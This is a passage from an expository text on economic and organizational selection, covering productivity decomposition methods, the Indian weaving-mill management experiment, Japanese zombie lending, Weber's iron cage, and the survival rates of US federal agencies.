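An older formula, based on work by Griliches and Regev, lies between the two. It measures entrants and closed firms against the industry's average over both dates, which is 94.6 in the example. It also averages each survivor's share over the two dates, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the data and removes the cross term. The three formulas give very different accounts of the same three firms:

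| Part | Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan | Griliches and Regev | Melitz and Polanec |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the survivor | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Entry of C | 2.0 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| Exit of B | 5.0 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| Total | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Melitz and Polanec give a simple case in which the older formulas give the wrong result. In an industry of identical firms whose productivity grows at the same rate, some firms close and identical new ones replace them. This turnover doesn't affect the industry's growth, but the formula of Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan attributes to entry a fraction of that growth equal to the entrants' market share.

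Plants that opened between 1977 and 1987 produced 21% of American manufacturing output in 1987, so net entry could have accounted for about 21% of multifactor productivity growth even if turnover had been entirely random. It actually accounted for 26%. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan point out that this exceeds net entry's share of activity, but the excess is small. On their published averages, Melitz and Polanec's formula would attribute less than a tenth of the growth to net entry. Closures of weak plants helped a little, and new plants were about as productive as surviving ones.

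Melitz and Polanec tested the formulas on manufacturing firms in Slovenia from 1995 to 2000, after the country had freed prices and privatized state firms. Of 3,867 firms operating in 1995, about 1,190 had gone by 2000, and some 1,900 new ones had opened. Labour productivity rose by 50.3 log points (a unit close to a percentage point when changes are small), divided as follows:

| Part, in log points | Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan | Griliches and Regev | Melitz and Polanec |
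|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement within survivors | 31.6 | 30.9 | 32.9 |
| Shifts of share among survivors | 2.9 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Entry | 9.9 | 4.1 | −2.3 |
| Exit | 6.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |

The estimates for improvement within surviving firms are close, at 61% to 65% of the total, although Melitz and Polanec's uses a simple average and the others weight firms by size. The estimates for replacement differ. Under the older formulas, new firms raised productivity and shifts among survivors hardly mattered. Under Melitz and Polanec's newer formula, new firms slightly lowered productivity, while more productive survivors grew relative to less productive ones.

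Melitz and Polanec say their survivor term gives the growth that would have occurred without entry or exit. That holds only if the survivors would have behaved the same way without it. If C's arrival drove B out of business and led A to improve, then without C the industry might have stayed at 90. Melitz and Polanec's formula is better for comparing today's entrants with today's survivors, and the older one for comparing entrants with the industry they joined, but neither shows what entry caused.

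### Why the length of the window matters

For Slovenia, the three formulas give similar estimates of the contribution of entry over one year, between −2.2 and −2.9 log points. Over five years, their estimates are 12 points apart. The longer the window, the more the survivors have improved since the starting date, and the better new firms compare with the industry's original average.

Plant turnover also accumulates over time. In American manufacturing, plants that close during a year account for about 2% of employment at the start of that year, and plants that open during the year account for about 1% at the end. Over ten years, the figures are 28% and 26%. A study of annual changes will therefore usually attribute less growth to entry and exit than a study of the same industry over a decade.

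Long windows also hide change inside young organizations. A comparison of 1977 with 1987 treats a plant that opened in 1978 only as an entrant, so it counts any later improvements by the plant's managers as entry. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan separated selection among new plants from improvement within them by following plants that had opened between 1972 and 1977. In 1977, the newcomers that would close within ten years had labour productivity about 17% below that of established plants that stayed open. Newcomers that would survive were about 6% below, and by 1987 they had narrowed the gap to less than 2%.

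The contribution of improvement within plants also varies with the business cycle. Using a version of Griliches and Regev's formula on five-year windows, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that it accounted for about 80% of multifactor productivity growth in upturns but only about 50% in downturns. Part of this gap may be a measurement problem, because plants that run below capacity in a recession look less efficient than they are.

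### Selection on profit, not efficiency

Most of these figures measure output by its value, since surveys rarely record how many loaves or bricks a plant made. So a plant can look productive either because it makes a lot from its inputs or because it charges high prices.

Suppose one bakery makes 100 loaves per hour of work and sells them at $2 each, while another makes 80 and sells them at $3. The first is physically more efficient, but the second takes in $240 an hour against the first's $200. If both have costs of $190 an hour, the second makes a profit of $50 an hour and the first makes $10. A rent rise of $20 an hour would put the more efficient bakery out of business and leave the other open. Customers might pay $3 because the bread is better or because there is no other bakery nearby.

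In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately. Physically efficient producers tended to charge less, while producers with high revenue per unit of input tended to charge more. Both efficiency and strong demand helped producers survive. Earlier studies had understated the effect of each because they combined the two in a single revenue measure, in which a low price partly offsets high efficiency.

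Markets select on profitability, which depends on demand and price as well as efficiency. This makes a firm's survival weaker evidence of good management. A firm that lasts may have efficient methods, a good location, loyal customers or a product that is hard to replace, and revenue data alone can't show which of these explain its survival.

Young producers also charged less than established ones, so measuring productivity by revenue makes them look less productive than they are. If C's prices are 10% below those of A and B, its revenue productivity of 95 is equivalent to a physical productivity of about 106. Using the physical figure would raise the entry term from 2.0 to about 6.2 in Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's formula, and from −2.8 to 1.4 in Melitz and Polanec's. Melitz and Polanec acknowledge that their productivity measure is based on revenue, so Slovenia's new firms may have been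 more efficient than the negative figure suggests.

### Falling business dynamism in the United States

Business dynamism, the rate at which firms open, close, grow and shrink, declined in the United States between the 1980s and the 2010s, as start-ups became a smaller share of all firms and fewer jobs moved between employers. With fewer firms opening and closing, an industry has to rely more on its existing firms to improve.

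Turnover can fall because selection has weakened or because firms have become more alike. Suppose firm A is 20 points more productive than firm B and gains 10 points of market share in a decade. If A keeps the same lead but gains only 5 points in the next decade, the market is responding less to differences in productivity. If A's lead has also halved, the market is responding to each point of difference as strongly as before. Telling these cases apart requires data on productivity as well as on openings and closures.

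The choice of measure affects the answer here too. Blackwood, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, compared two common measures in American manufacturing. One is supposed to capture distortions that keep labour and capital from moving to where they would earn the most, and the other captures firms' underlying productivity and demand. The two are highly correlated, vary about equally among firms and have similar relationships with growth and survival. But estimates of how well the economy allocates its resources, and of how much this allocation has worsened, depend critically on which measure is used.

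### What the split shows about members' aims

Someone may have intended the change even when the between, entry and exit terms are large. C's founder may have set out to build a better factory than B's, and B's owner may have closed it because of old age.

The within term, like the second term of the Price equation, doesn't measure what managers wanted. A may have improved only because C was taking its customers. *Lessons from a Career in Productivity Research* (Baily, 2023) concludes from comparisons of the same industries in different countries that strong competition is good for productivity. Some of that benefit could come from closures and some from firms that improve to avoid closing. Pettit's virtual selection could work the same way, with the prospect of failure keeping firms efficient even in years when none fails.

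A large within term is therefore evidence against strong inertia, but not against competitive pressure. To separate that pressure from managers' own ambitions, researchers could compare similar firms before and after a new competitor enters only some of their markets. If firms improved more in those markets, and had not already been improving faster there, competition would probably be the reason. Researchers would also need to track firms that closed, because the average among survivors could rise just because the competitor drove out firms that could not improve.

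## Why inefficient organizations survive

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity. They would be about equally productive if markets quickly removed the inefficient ones. Economists call the spread in productivity "productivity dispersion" and often measure it with the 90/10 ratio. This is the productivity of the plant that is more productive than 90% of the plants in an industry, divided by that of the plant that is more productive than only 10%. A ratio of 1 would mean that both plants get the same output from the same inputs.

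### How far apart producers are

Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compares plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of multifactor productivity within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. On average, the more productive plant makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured labour, capital and materials. Syverson's figures imply a ratio of about 1.6 in an industry one standard deviation below the average and about 2.3 in an industry one standard deviation above it.

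In China and India the average ratio is over 5. All these figures measure output by revenue. Efficient producers tend to charge less, so the gaps in physical efficiency are even wider.

Hsieh and Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, estimated how much such gaps lower productivity by comparing plants' marginal products, the extra output each plant would get from one more worker or machine. If another loom would add $30,000 a year to one mill's output but only $10,000 to a second mill's, moving a loom from the second mill to the first would raise the industry's annual output by $20,000. If successful firms reliably expanded, as Friedman assumed, they would already have bought more looms and the gap would have narrowed. Hsieh and Klenow calculated that reducing these gaps to the American level would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and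 40–60% in India.

The wide spread in productivity matters more because differences between plants persist from year to year. Syverson reports that 60–80% of a plant's lead or shortfall, measured on a logarithmic scale, remains a year later. At that rate, half of a typical gap would be gone after one and a half to three years. Errors in the yearly data make gaps seem to fade faster than they do, so the true figure is probably longer. Even so, an unproductive plant with three years of savings may recover before losses force it to close.

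More productive plants are more likely to survive in almost every country and period that economists have studied. Selection therefore favors productive plants, but plants still vary widely in productivity.

### An experiment in Indian weaving mills

Firms that look badly run may only be responding to different conditions. Where wages are low, for example, a mill might sensibly pay people to mend faulty cloth instead of preventing the faults. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) tested this possibility on 17 family-owned firms that wove cotton cloth near Mumbai. They averaged about 270 employees, and their plants were typically about 20 years old.

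Consultants spent a month at each of 20 plants, diagnosing problems and recommending changes from a list of 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, servicing looms before they broke down and tracking yarn. The researchers had picked 11 of the firms at random, and the consultants stayed at 14 of those firms' plants for four more months to help make the changes. The other six plants were the controls.

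The share of the 38 practices in use rose by 38 percentage points at the plants that got the extra help and by 12 points at the control plants. In the published article, Bloom and colleagues estimated that productivity rose 17% in the first year, up from their estimate of 11% in the 2011 draft. They also estimated that profits roughly doubled, rising by about $325,000 a year per plant. The profit figure is less certain, because owners would not show their accounts and the researchers had to work it out from changes in defects, stocks and output.

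The owners had not already made the changes, even though the changes themselves cost less than $3,000 per firm. The consultants recorded a reason for every practice that a plant did not use. Owners had never heard of about 15% of the practices. Mistaken beliefs about whether a practice would be profitable accounted for slightly over 45% of the initial failures to adopt. Many owners thought their cloth was good enough because it was as good as their neighbours'. The firms invested an average of $880,000 each over the two years, so lack of money was not the direct obstacle, though hiring the same consultants at market rates would have cost about $250,000.

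J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* calls this evidence on the owners' reasons speculative. The consultants were judging why owners had not followed the consultants' own recommendations, and they may have found it easier to record ignorance than reluctance. But the owners' mistake about quality is easy to believe. An owner who compares the mill only with equally bad mills sees no sign that anything is wrong. Imitation will then spread ordinary methods instead of the good ones Alchian expected it to spread.

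Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, revisited all 17 firms in 2017. Both groups of plants had dropped some practices, but the plants that had received the extra help were still 14 percentage points ahead. After adjusting for the practices each plant had used at the start, the researchers estimated the lasting effect of that help at about 20 percentage points.

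| Share of the 38 practices in use | Before | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with four months' extra help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

In the plants that had received the extra help, the arrival of a new plant manager accounted for more than half of the practices dropped. Many of these practices therefore lacked a routine's expected ability to outlast the people who perform it. The practices that survived had also spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread from one firm in the study to another. Although the method roughly doubled profits, it was not fully stable within firms or easily copied between them.

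None of the six control firms had closed. The only firm that was closing had received the full programme of help. Its owner had died without close male relatives, and his widow was selling the business, whose site would become housing. Six control firms are too few to show that bad management does not make closure more likely. If each had faced a 2% chance of closing every year, the chance of all six lasting nine years would still be about one in three. With a 10% chance of closing every year, it would be less than 1%.

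### Limited competition

Protection from imports lets firms survive at a wider range of costs. India, for example, had a 50% tariff on imported fabric. Suppose a Chinese mill can deliver cloth at $1.00 a metre. With the tariff, the cloth costs Indian buyers $1.50, so an Indian mill can spend $1.40 a metre and still make money. Without the tariff, a mill that spends more than $1.00 would lose money by matching the Chinese price. Under the tariff, mills' costs can therefore differ by 40% or more without any of the mills failing.

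Better domestic rivals could put the same pressure on inefficient firms as imports do, but only if those rivals grew or new ones entered. In this industry, rivals grew little and few new ones entered, for reasons that had more to do with families than with tariffs.

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, found a similar pattern in richer countries. They interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices. Firms facing more competition had better scores. This could be because competition closes badly managed firms or because it makes managers work harder, and a survey taken at one date can't separate the two explanations. It is also unclear in theory whether competition makes managers work harder. A manager has more reason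 to fear bankruptcy in a competitive market, but thinner profits also mean that cutting costs may bring a smaller bonus.

### Family ownership

In all of the Indian firms, only members of the owning family could make major decisions about money, purchasing or hiring. Owners feared that an outside manager would buy yarn from friends at inflated prices and take a kickback, and Indian courts were too slow to get the money back. A firm could therefore grow only as far as the family could supervise it.

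As a result, the size of a firm depended more on the owner's relatives than on how well the owner ran it. Bloom and colleagues found that a firm's employment had a correlation of 0.69 with the number of brothers and sons its leading director had, and 0.22 with the quality of its management. The best-managed firm had just one plant, largely because its owner had no brothers or sons to run another. These correlations are rough because they come from only 17 firms, but they suggest that growth in this industry favoured large families at least as much as good management.

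Family ownership does not always have this effect. In Bloom and Van Reenen's survey, the badly managed family firms were those that passed control to the eldest son. Family firms that chose a chief executive from among all their relatives were managed no worse than other firms, and those that hired an outsider were managed slightly better. Eldest-son succession and weak competition together accounted for about half of the tail of badly run firms.

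A family may also keep a poor business going because its members enjoy running it. If outside investors would close a firm earning less than 8% on its capital but the family accepts 3%, the family's firm can survive with higher costs than its rivals. It still has to cover those costs, so the family's willingness to accept a lower return weakens selection without removing it.

### Lenders who keep insolvent borrowers alive

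A firm that can't cover its costs may survive if someone keeps lending to it. In Japan, share prices fell by about 60% within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the decade after 1992. Many borrowers could no longer repay their banks. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) examines why the banks kept lending to them.

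International rules required each bank to hold a minimum amount of capital, and writing off a bad loan used up some of that capital. A bank that classed a loan of 100 million yen as "at risk" usually had to set aside 70 million. If it restructured the loan, for instance by cutting the interest rate, it had to set aside at most 15 million and could hope that the borrower would recover or that the government would pay. Officials also pressed banks to keep lending to small firms. Each bank was protecting its own balance sheet, so an industry could fill with insolvent firms without any bank wanting that result.

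Caballero and colleagues called the insolvent borrowers zombies. They estimated the lowest interest bill that a healthy firm with the same debts could expect, and counted any firm that paid less as a zombie. They ignored profits because defining zombies as unprofitable firms would have made industries with many zombies look unprofitable by definition. Their method can miss a firm that takes out new loans at normal rates to pay off old ones.

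By the early 2000s, about 30% of listed firms outside finance were zombies on this measure, and they held about 15% of the assets. They kept workers and customers that better firms could have used, which pushed wages up and prices down. In industries where zombies became more common, healthy firms invested less and hired more slowly. Caballero and colleagues extrapolate an investment loss of between 4% and 36% a year, depending on the industry. They also cite studies which found that, in many Japanese industries, the firms that closed had been more productive than those that stayed open, so selection in those industries was lowering average productivity.

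Researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, later used a simpler test that works across many countries. They counted a firm as a zombie if it was at least ten years old and its profits had not covered its interest payments for three years running. In *The Walking Dead?* (2017), Müge Adalet McGowan, Dan Andrews and Valentine Millot found that the share of capital in such firms had risen in several countries since the mid-2000s, and that healthy firms grew less where the share was higher. The test also counts some sound businesses with too much debt as zombies. An efficient mill that borrowed heavily just before a recession may fail the test, and a lender who keeps it open may be saving a good firm.

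### Permanently failing organizations

In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), the sociologists Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker explained why some organizations stay open despite performing badly for years by almost anyone's standard. They attributed this to a conflict of interest. Owners want a good return and would rather close a business that doesn't provide one. Staff, customers, suppliers and the surrounding town depend on the business in other ways, and may want it open even more as its prospects get worse. If these groups have enough power, they keep the business open even though its performance doesn't recover.

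Suppose a factory earns its owners $1 million a year, but they could sell the site and earn $4 million a year from the proceeds. Its 500 workers would each lose $10,000 a year if they had to find other jobs. If each worker accepts a pay cut of $6,000 a year, the owners' income rises to $4 million and they no longer have a reason to sell. Each worker is still $4,000 a year better off than if the factory had closed. The pay cut keeps the factory open without making it any more efficient.

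Members' aims do decide survival in this case. If the workers had cared less about their jobs or had better offers elsewhere, the factory would have closed, even with the same goods and costs. The aims that matter are those of people who can offer or withhold something, whether wages, votes or orders. These people may want only for the organization to continue, and have no view about how it works or what its founders intended. Selection can still operate among such organizations, but it favors those whose closure would hurt powerful people. A private factory eventually exhausts its workers' savings or the town's patience, but government agencies may last longer because they rely on taxes.

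Keeping the factory open may also not have been a mistake. Closing it would have gained the owners $3 million a year but cost the workers $5 million, a loss that productivity figures leave out.

### How much of the spread is real

Critics reply that much of the measured dispersion in productivity is not evidence of badly run firms. Researchers can adjust only for the inputs they observe. If one mill's weavers are more skilled but the data record only hours, the difference in skill appears as a difference in productivity. Mistakes on survey forms also appear as differences in productivity. If errors made up half of the variance in the American data and had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the true 90/10 ratio would be about 1.58 instead of 1.92.

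Another reply is that adjustment is costly. John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker argued in *Dynamic Inputs and Resource (Mis)Allocation* (2014) that firms have to choose their machinery before they know how productive they will be. If two owners build identical factories and one does well while the other does badly, the first will earn more per machine until it can expand, even though neither owner made a mistake and nothing is blocking the market. These gaps will be larger where productivity varies more from year to year, and the economists found that differences in this volatility could account for most of the variation among countries in the dispersion of returns to capital. Risk has a similar effect, since a factory with uncertain earnings must offer investors a higher return on average.

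John Haltiwanger, Robert Kulick and Chad Syverson criticized Hsieh and Klenow's method in *Misallocation Measures* (2018). The method treats a plant's high revenue per unit of input as a sign that something is stopping the plant from growing. That inference requires specific assumptions about how customers respond to prices and how costs change with output. Haltiwanger, Kulick and Syverson tested these assumptions on American products for which both prices and quantities were known, and found that they did not hold. A plant may have high revenue per unit of input because its product has become popular. The estimated gains for China and India are therefore better read as the results of one model than as measurements of waste.

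Productivity can vary widely among firms even when selection is strong. When many new firms enter an American industry, productivity differences tend to widen over the next few years and then narrow, while productivity growth first slows and then picks up. One would expect this pattern if newcomers tried different methods and the market then sorted them. A single year's productivity ratio can't show whether an industry is in the middle of this process or its inefficient firms are safe from being driven out.

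The Indian experiment avoids most of these objections because the researchers chose at random which firms got help and could count defects and broken looms. It shows that some of the gap is real, but also that one cause leaves much of it unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, a 17% gain would close only about a tenth of a five-to-one gap, though the mills had adopted only some of the practices. In *The New Empirical Economics of Management*, Bloom, Lemos and colleagues give a preliminary estimate that management accounts for about a quarter of productivity gaps within and between countries.

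### What happens when competition gets tougher

If weak competition protects inefficient firms, stronger competition should remove them or force them to improve. Concrete is a good test because it sets quickly, so a plant can sell only to nearby builders. In a 2004 study of American concrete plants, Syverson compared markets where customers were close together and could easily switch suppliers with markets where they were spread out. In the denser markets, plants were more productive on average and differed less in productivity, mainly because fewer very inefficient plants had survived. An unusually productive plant would also raise the average, but it would not reduce the number of very inefficient ones.

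Competition from trade raised productivity both by making existing plants improve and by moving resources to better plants. Nina Pavcnik found that after Chile opened its markets in the 1970s, plants that competed with imports improved, but more of the rise in manufacturing productivity came from resources moving to better plants. James Schmitz found that North American iron ore mines gained mostly through improvement at existing mines. Their output per hour had changed little for a decade, then roughly doubled within a few years after Brazilian ore threatened their markets in the early 1980s. Much of the gain came from new work rules at mines that stayed open. The miners and managers could have changed the rules earlier, but did so only when closure became likely. This fits Pettit's idea of virtual selection well, except that the threat had no effect until it was visible.

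### How much pressure remains

Selection can therefore be strong against some traits and very weak against others. Suppose regular maintenance lowers a mill's chance of closing from 5% a year to 4%, and new mills adopt each practice in proportion to its share among the survivors. Maintenance would take about 210 years to spread from half of the mills to 90% of them, compared with about 19 years for strictness among the hypothetical lenders. If the well-maintained mills also grew 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest, their share of output would still need about 73 years for the same rise. Owners would have changed their methods or machines several times by then, so differences in survival could explain only a small part of how mills are maintained.

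Suppose a reckless way of buying yarn gives a mill a 50% chance of closing each year, and nobody will cover its losses. The share of mills that buy carefully would rise from half to 90% in less than four years. If a bank, a family or a town does cover the losses, the reckless mills may last as long as the careful ones. Which mills survive then depends on their ability to keep that support.

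## Weber's iron cage and the survival of government agencies

Weber (1905) wrote in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* that once capitalism has taken hold, a manufacturer who keeps acting against its norms will "just as inevitably be eliminated" as a worker who won't adapt will lose his job. Some badly run mills, however, stay open for decades because a bank, a family or a town supports them. Weber later argued that government offices are very hard to get rid of.

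### Elimination and training

Weber wanted to know why people had come to treat making money as a duty. His main example was Benjamin Franklin's advice to tradesmen. Franklin wrote that a creditor who hears your hammer at five in the morning will wait another six months for his money, but one who sees you at a billiard table will ask for it the next day. The creditor hears the hammering but can't tell the reason for it, so a tradesman who believes in hard work and one who only wants credit get the same terms. Weber saw that by this logic the appearance of virtue would be enough, though he thought Franklin meant more than that.

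Weber also denied that modern capitalism depends on anyone consciously accepting its ethic. He wrote that it "educates and selects" the people it needs, so the distinction between adaptation and selection applies here to individual people. An employer whose workers go home as soon as they have earned enough for the day can train them to stay until evening, which is adaptation, or replace them with steadier people, which is selection.

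Weber describes a mower who earned 1 mark an acre and mowed 2½ acres a day. When his employer raised the rate to 1¼ marks, he mowed only 2 acres a day, because that still earned him the 2½ marks he was used to.

Weber argued that selection could make the capitalist way of life dominant only after whole groups, not a few isolated people, had already adopted it. Its origin therefore needed a separate explanation, which he looked for in Puritan religion. People were complaining about calculating profit-seekers in New England as early as 1632, before a capitalist economy had developed there. Preachers and graduates had founded those colonies for religious reasons, yet capitalism went further in them than in the southern colonies, which large capitalists had founded for business. The replicator equation likewise describes how existing types spread or decline, but not how they first arise.

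Weber's "inevitably" is too strong for the elimination, since the Indian mill owners put family control ahead of growth and stayed in business. He did add "in the long run", but he didn't say how long that was.

### A cage or a shell

At the end of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Weber wrote that the Puritan wanted to work in a calling, whereas people born into the modern economy have to. The Puritan minister Richard Baxter had taught that care for worldly goods should lie on the shoulders like a light cloak that one can throw off at any time. Weber wrote that fate had turned the cloak into a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, which the American sociologist Talcott Parsons translated in 1930 as "iron cage".

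*The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"* (Baehr, 2001) argues that Parsons's translation, "iron cage," loses part of Weber's meaning. Steel, unlike iron, is a human invention and suggests modern industry. *Gehäuse* can mean a shell, a casing or a dwelling, and a shell follows more naturally from Weber's image of a cloak because both can be worn. Weber could have written *eiserner Käfig* if he had wanted an iron cage.

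In 1975 Parsons didn't remember having John Bunyan in mind when he chose the phrase "iron cage", but in 1979 he was fairly sure he had looked up Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, where a despairing man sits in an iron cage. Baehr finds the parallel misleading because Bunyan's prisoner is miserable, while the people Weber foresaw are pleased with themselves.

The translation affects what one would expect if competitive pressure stopped. A cage leaves the prisoner unchanged, so someone who got out would go back to mowing two acres. But a shell is part of the animal, so if capitalism has reshaped people in that way, they would go on working as before even if no competitor threatened them. The shell therefore fits Weber's claim about training better. Weber allowed that new prophets or a revival of old ideals might still change the outcome. Baehr accepts that "iron cage" has become a useful idea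 in its own right, and the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell borrowed it for a theory of why organizations grow alike.

### Weber on bureaucracy

In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, Weber described bureaucracy as administration by trained, salaried, full-time officials who have fixed duties and ranks, follow written rules and keep files. A tax office of this kind differs from a landowner who collects taxes for the king in his spare time. Weber thought bureaucracy was superior to older kinds of administration, as machines are to hand production. He thought it was faster, more precise and more predictable, and often cheaper in the end than even administration by unpaid gentlemen.

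Weber's iron cage argument is partly a claim about selection. If bureaucratic states and firms win more wars and customers, their rivals will disappear or copy them, and bureaucracy will spread. Testing this claim would require comparing bureaucratic organizations with non-bureaucratic rivals.

Weber's reasons for thinking that bureaucracy lasts have more to do with discipline and dependence. An official's income and career depend on carrying out instructions, and no single official can stop or redirect the whole apparatus. Meanwhile, the population comes to rely on the offices for order and supplies, and would face chaos if they closed. A state on a remote island with no rivals could keep its bureaucracy for centuries for these reasons, without any selection among states. (The state depends on its citizens too, for taxes and soldiers, though some states need them less than others.)

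Weber also thought that a bureaucracy would work for whoever controlled it. An occupying army can keep most of the officials and replace only those at the top, and the French administration had carried on much the same through every change of regime since Napoleon. But he added that a minister is an amateur surrounded by experts and may have less control than it seems.

None of this implies that any particular office is permanent. People may depend on the collection of taxes without depending on the agency that currently collects them. Later American writers made the stronger claim that individual agencies almost never disappear, which researchers can check by counting how many do.

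### Counting the deaths of American agencies

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) compared the organizations inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 15% of the 1923 organizations had disappeared by 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) listed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had closed by the end of that period. Lewis gives this as 62%, but it is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article. A smaller study, *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010), followed 63 agencies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, when his New Deal programmes greatly expanded the government.

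| | Kaufman | Lewis | Boin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies at risk | Open in 1923 | Created 1946–97 | Created 1933–36 |
| Share that ended | 15% by 1973 | 59% by end of 1997 | 75% by 2007 |
| What counts as an end | The boundary around the group disappears | Abolition, or a change of name, location and function together | Abolition, merger or split |

Kaufman's figure means that about 0.3% of agencies closed each year. Lewis's data contain 251 closures over 6,550 agency-years, or about 3.8% a year, which is more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

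Much of the gap comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman compared the agencies open in 1923 with those open in 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed between those dates. If the government had opened 200 agencies in 1930 and closed 120 of them by 1960, he would have counted 80 new agencies and no deaths. Lewis describes Kaufman's result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, or only 6%, but the 421 include agencies that were counted because they were open in 1973 and so could not have appeared as deaths.

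Kaufman's agencies were also unusually likely to survive. Boin and colleagues report that he admitted his selection favoured continuity, and many of the agencies carried out core state functions. Lewis followed every agency from its first year, when the risk of closure is likely to be higher. His population and the New Deal one had each lost about half of their agencies within 12 years.

The definitions widen the gap further. Lewis counted an agency as dead if its name, location and function all changed, even if its staff stayed and kept some of their work. For example, he treated the National Archives and Records Service of 1949 as a new agency, although it kept much of the character of its predecessor, the National Archives Establishment. Kaufman would have recorded a death only if the group itself had ceased to be distinct. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, in *Do Adaptation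 and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, think Kaufman's selection may have been too conservative and Lewis's criteria may have inflated the death rate. The claim that agencies almost never die is wrong for those founded since the 1930s, although neither figure is a definitive measure of agency mortality.

Weber's claim holds up better for the work agencies do than for the agencies themselves. Lewis notes that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorized it. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining work. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) likewise distinguish between ending an agency and ending a policy. Many of the agency deaths Lewis counts are therefore more like the break-up and sale of a firm than a closure that leaves customers with nothing.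 Weber's argument about dependence could be right even though individual agencies die often.

### Political support in place of profit

An agency can usually survive without customers who will pay more than its services cost, but it needs a legal mandate and money, and politicians can withdraw both. In the early 1950s, for example, congressional investigators found outside influence over loans from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender. Both parties agreed about the problem, but Democrats wanted to reorganize the agency and Republicans wanted to abolish it. Its prospects therefore depended on which party was in power, even though its record was the same.

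An agency can even lose support by doing good work, for instance when a forecast is unwelcome because it is right. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics after its cotton price predictions annoyed some members of Congress and its survey of a Mississippi community annoyed southern conservatives.

Lewis estimated how such politics affect an agency's yearly risk of closure. The risk is about 67% higher when the president belongs to a different party from the president under whom the agency began. A yearly risk of 3% would then rise to 5%, reducing the chance of surviving eight years from 78% to 66%. The risk also roughly doubles when one party controls both Congress and the White House, because the agency's defenders are then less likely to hold either branch. In wartime, when presidents reorganize the government, the risk is about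 two and a half times as high as in peacetime.

An agency's legal basis also matters. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by an executive decision, which a later president can reverse alone. Boin and colleagues report that Lewis's later research also found a lower risk for agencies that stood outside existing departments, had heads with fixed terms and limited how many appointees could come from one party. Among the New Deal agencies, those with a basis in law lasted 37 years on average, and the others lasted 23. These differences don't prove that legal form protects an agency, because a coalition strong enough to pass a law may also be strong enough to defend the agency later.

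Changes of government alone would not push the population of agencies in a steady direction, since Republicans threaten Democratic agencies and Democrats threaten Republican ones. But a statute or a fixed term protects an agency from both. Suppose the government starts with no agencies, founds ten a year by statute and ten by executive order, and closes 2% of the statutory ones and 4% of the others every year. After 50 years, 59% of the agencies are statutory, and the share eventually settles at two thirds. Each party may have wanted to protect only its own agencies, but every later president has less control over the government. Lewis (2004) warned in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* of "an accumulation of agencies over which they have little control".

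This is hard to reconcile with Weber's idea that a bureaucracy serves any master. If it did, a new president could redirect a hostile agency and would not need to abolish it. Lewis observes that an agency's location and number of political appointees affect how much influence politicians have over it. Breaking up an agency and moving its work may therefore be a way to gain the control that Weber took for granted.

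Agencies also close when no hostile party is in power. Of the New Deal agencies that closed, 83% did so while Democrats controlled both Congress and the White House. Some were relief organizations, which lasted only eight years on average, and the emergency they served had passed. Politicians may also keep an agency they dislike. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) point out that closing an agency is costly and irreversible, and its replacement may be no better. If an agency wastes $5 million a year and replacing it would cost $100 million, even a hostile government might reasonably leave it alone.

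The pattern is similar under parliamentary government, which gives ministers more direct control. *The Politics of Agency Death* followed British executive agencies, which carry out government services under ministers, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media coverage. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Targets are an imperfect measure, since an agency may have easy ones, but these results give little sign that closures weeded out poor performers.

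Organizational ecologists would expect agencies that change their core to be more likely to close. Kuipers and colleagues tested this on 142 independent US federal agencies. In the working paper, changes to an agency's core had no significant effect on its survival. In the published version, they concluded that agencies which changed proactively were more likely to close, but that resisting change did not significantly improve an agency's chances. The published findings support the ecologists' warning about change more than their claim that selection favours rigidity, but the two versions differ enough to warrant caution about both.

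### Do agencies that protect their budgets last longer?

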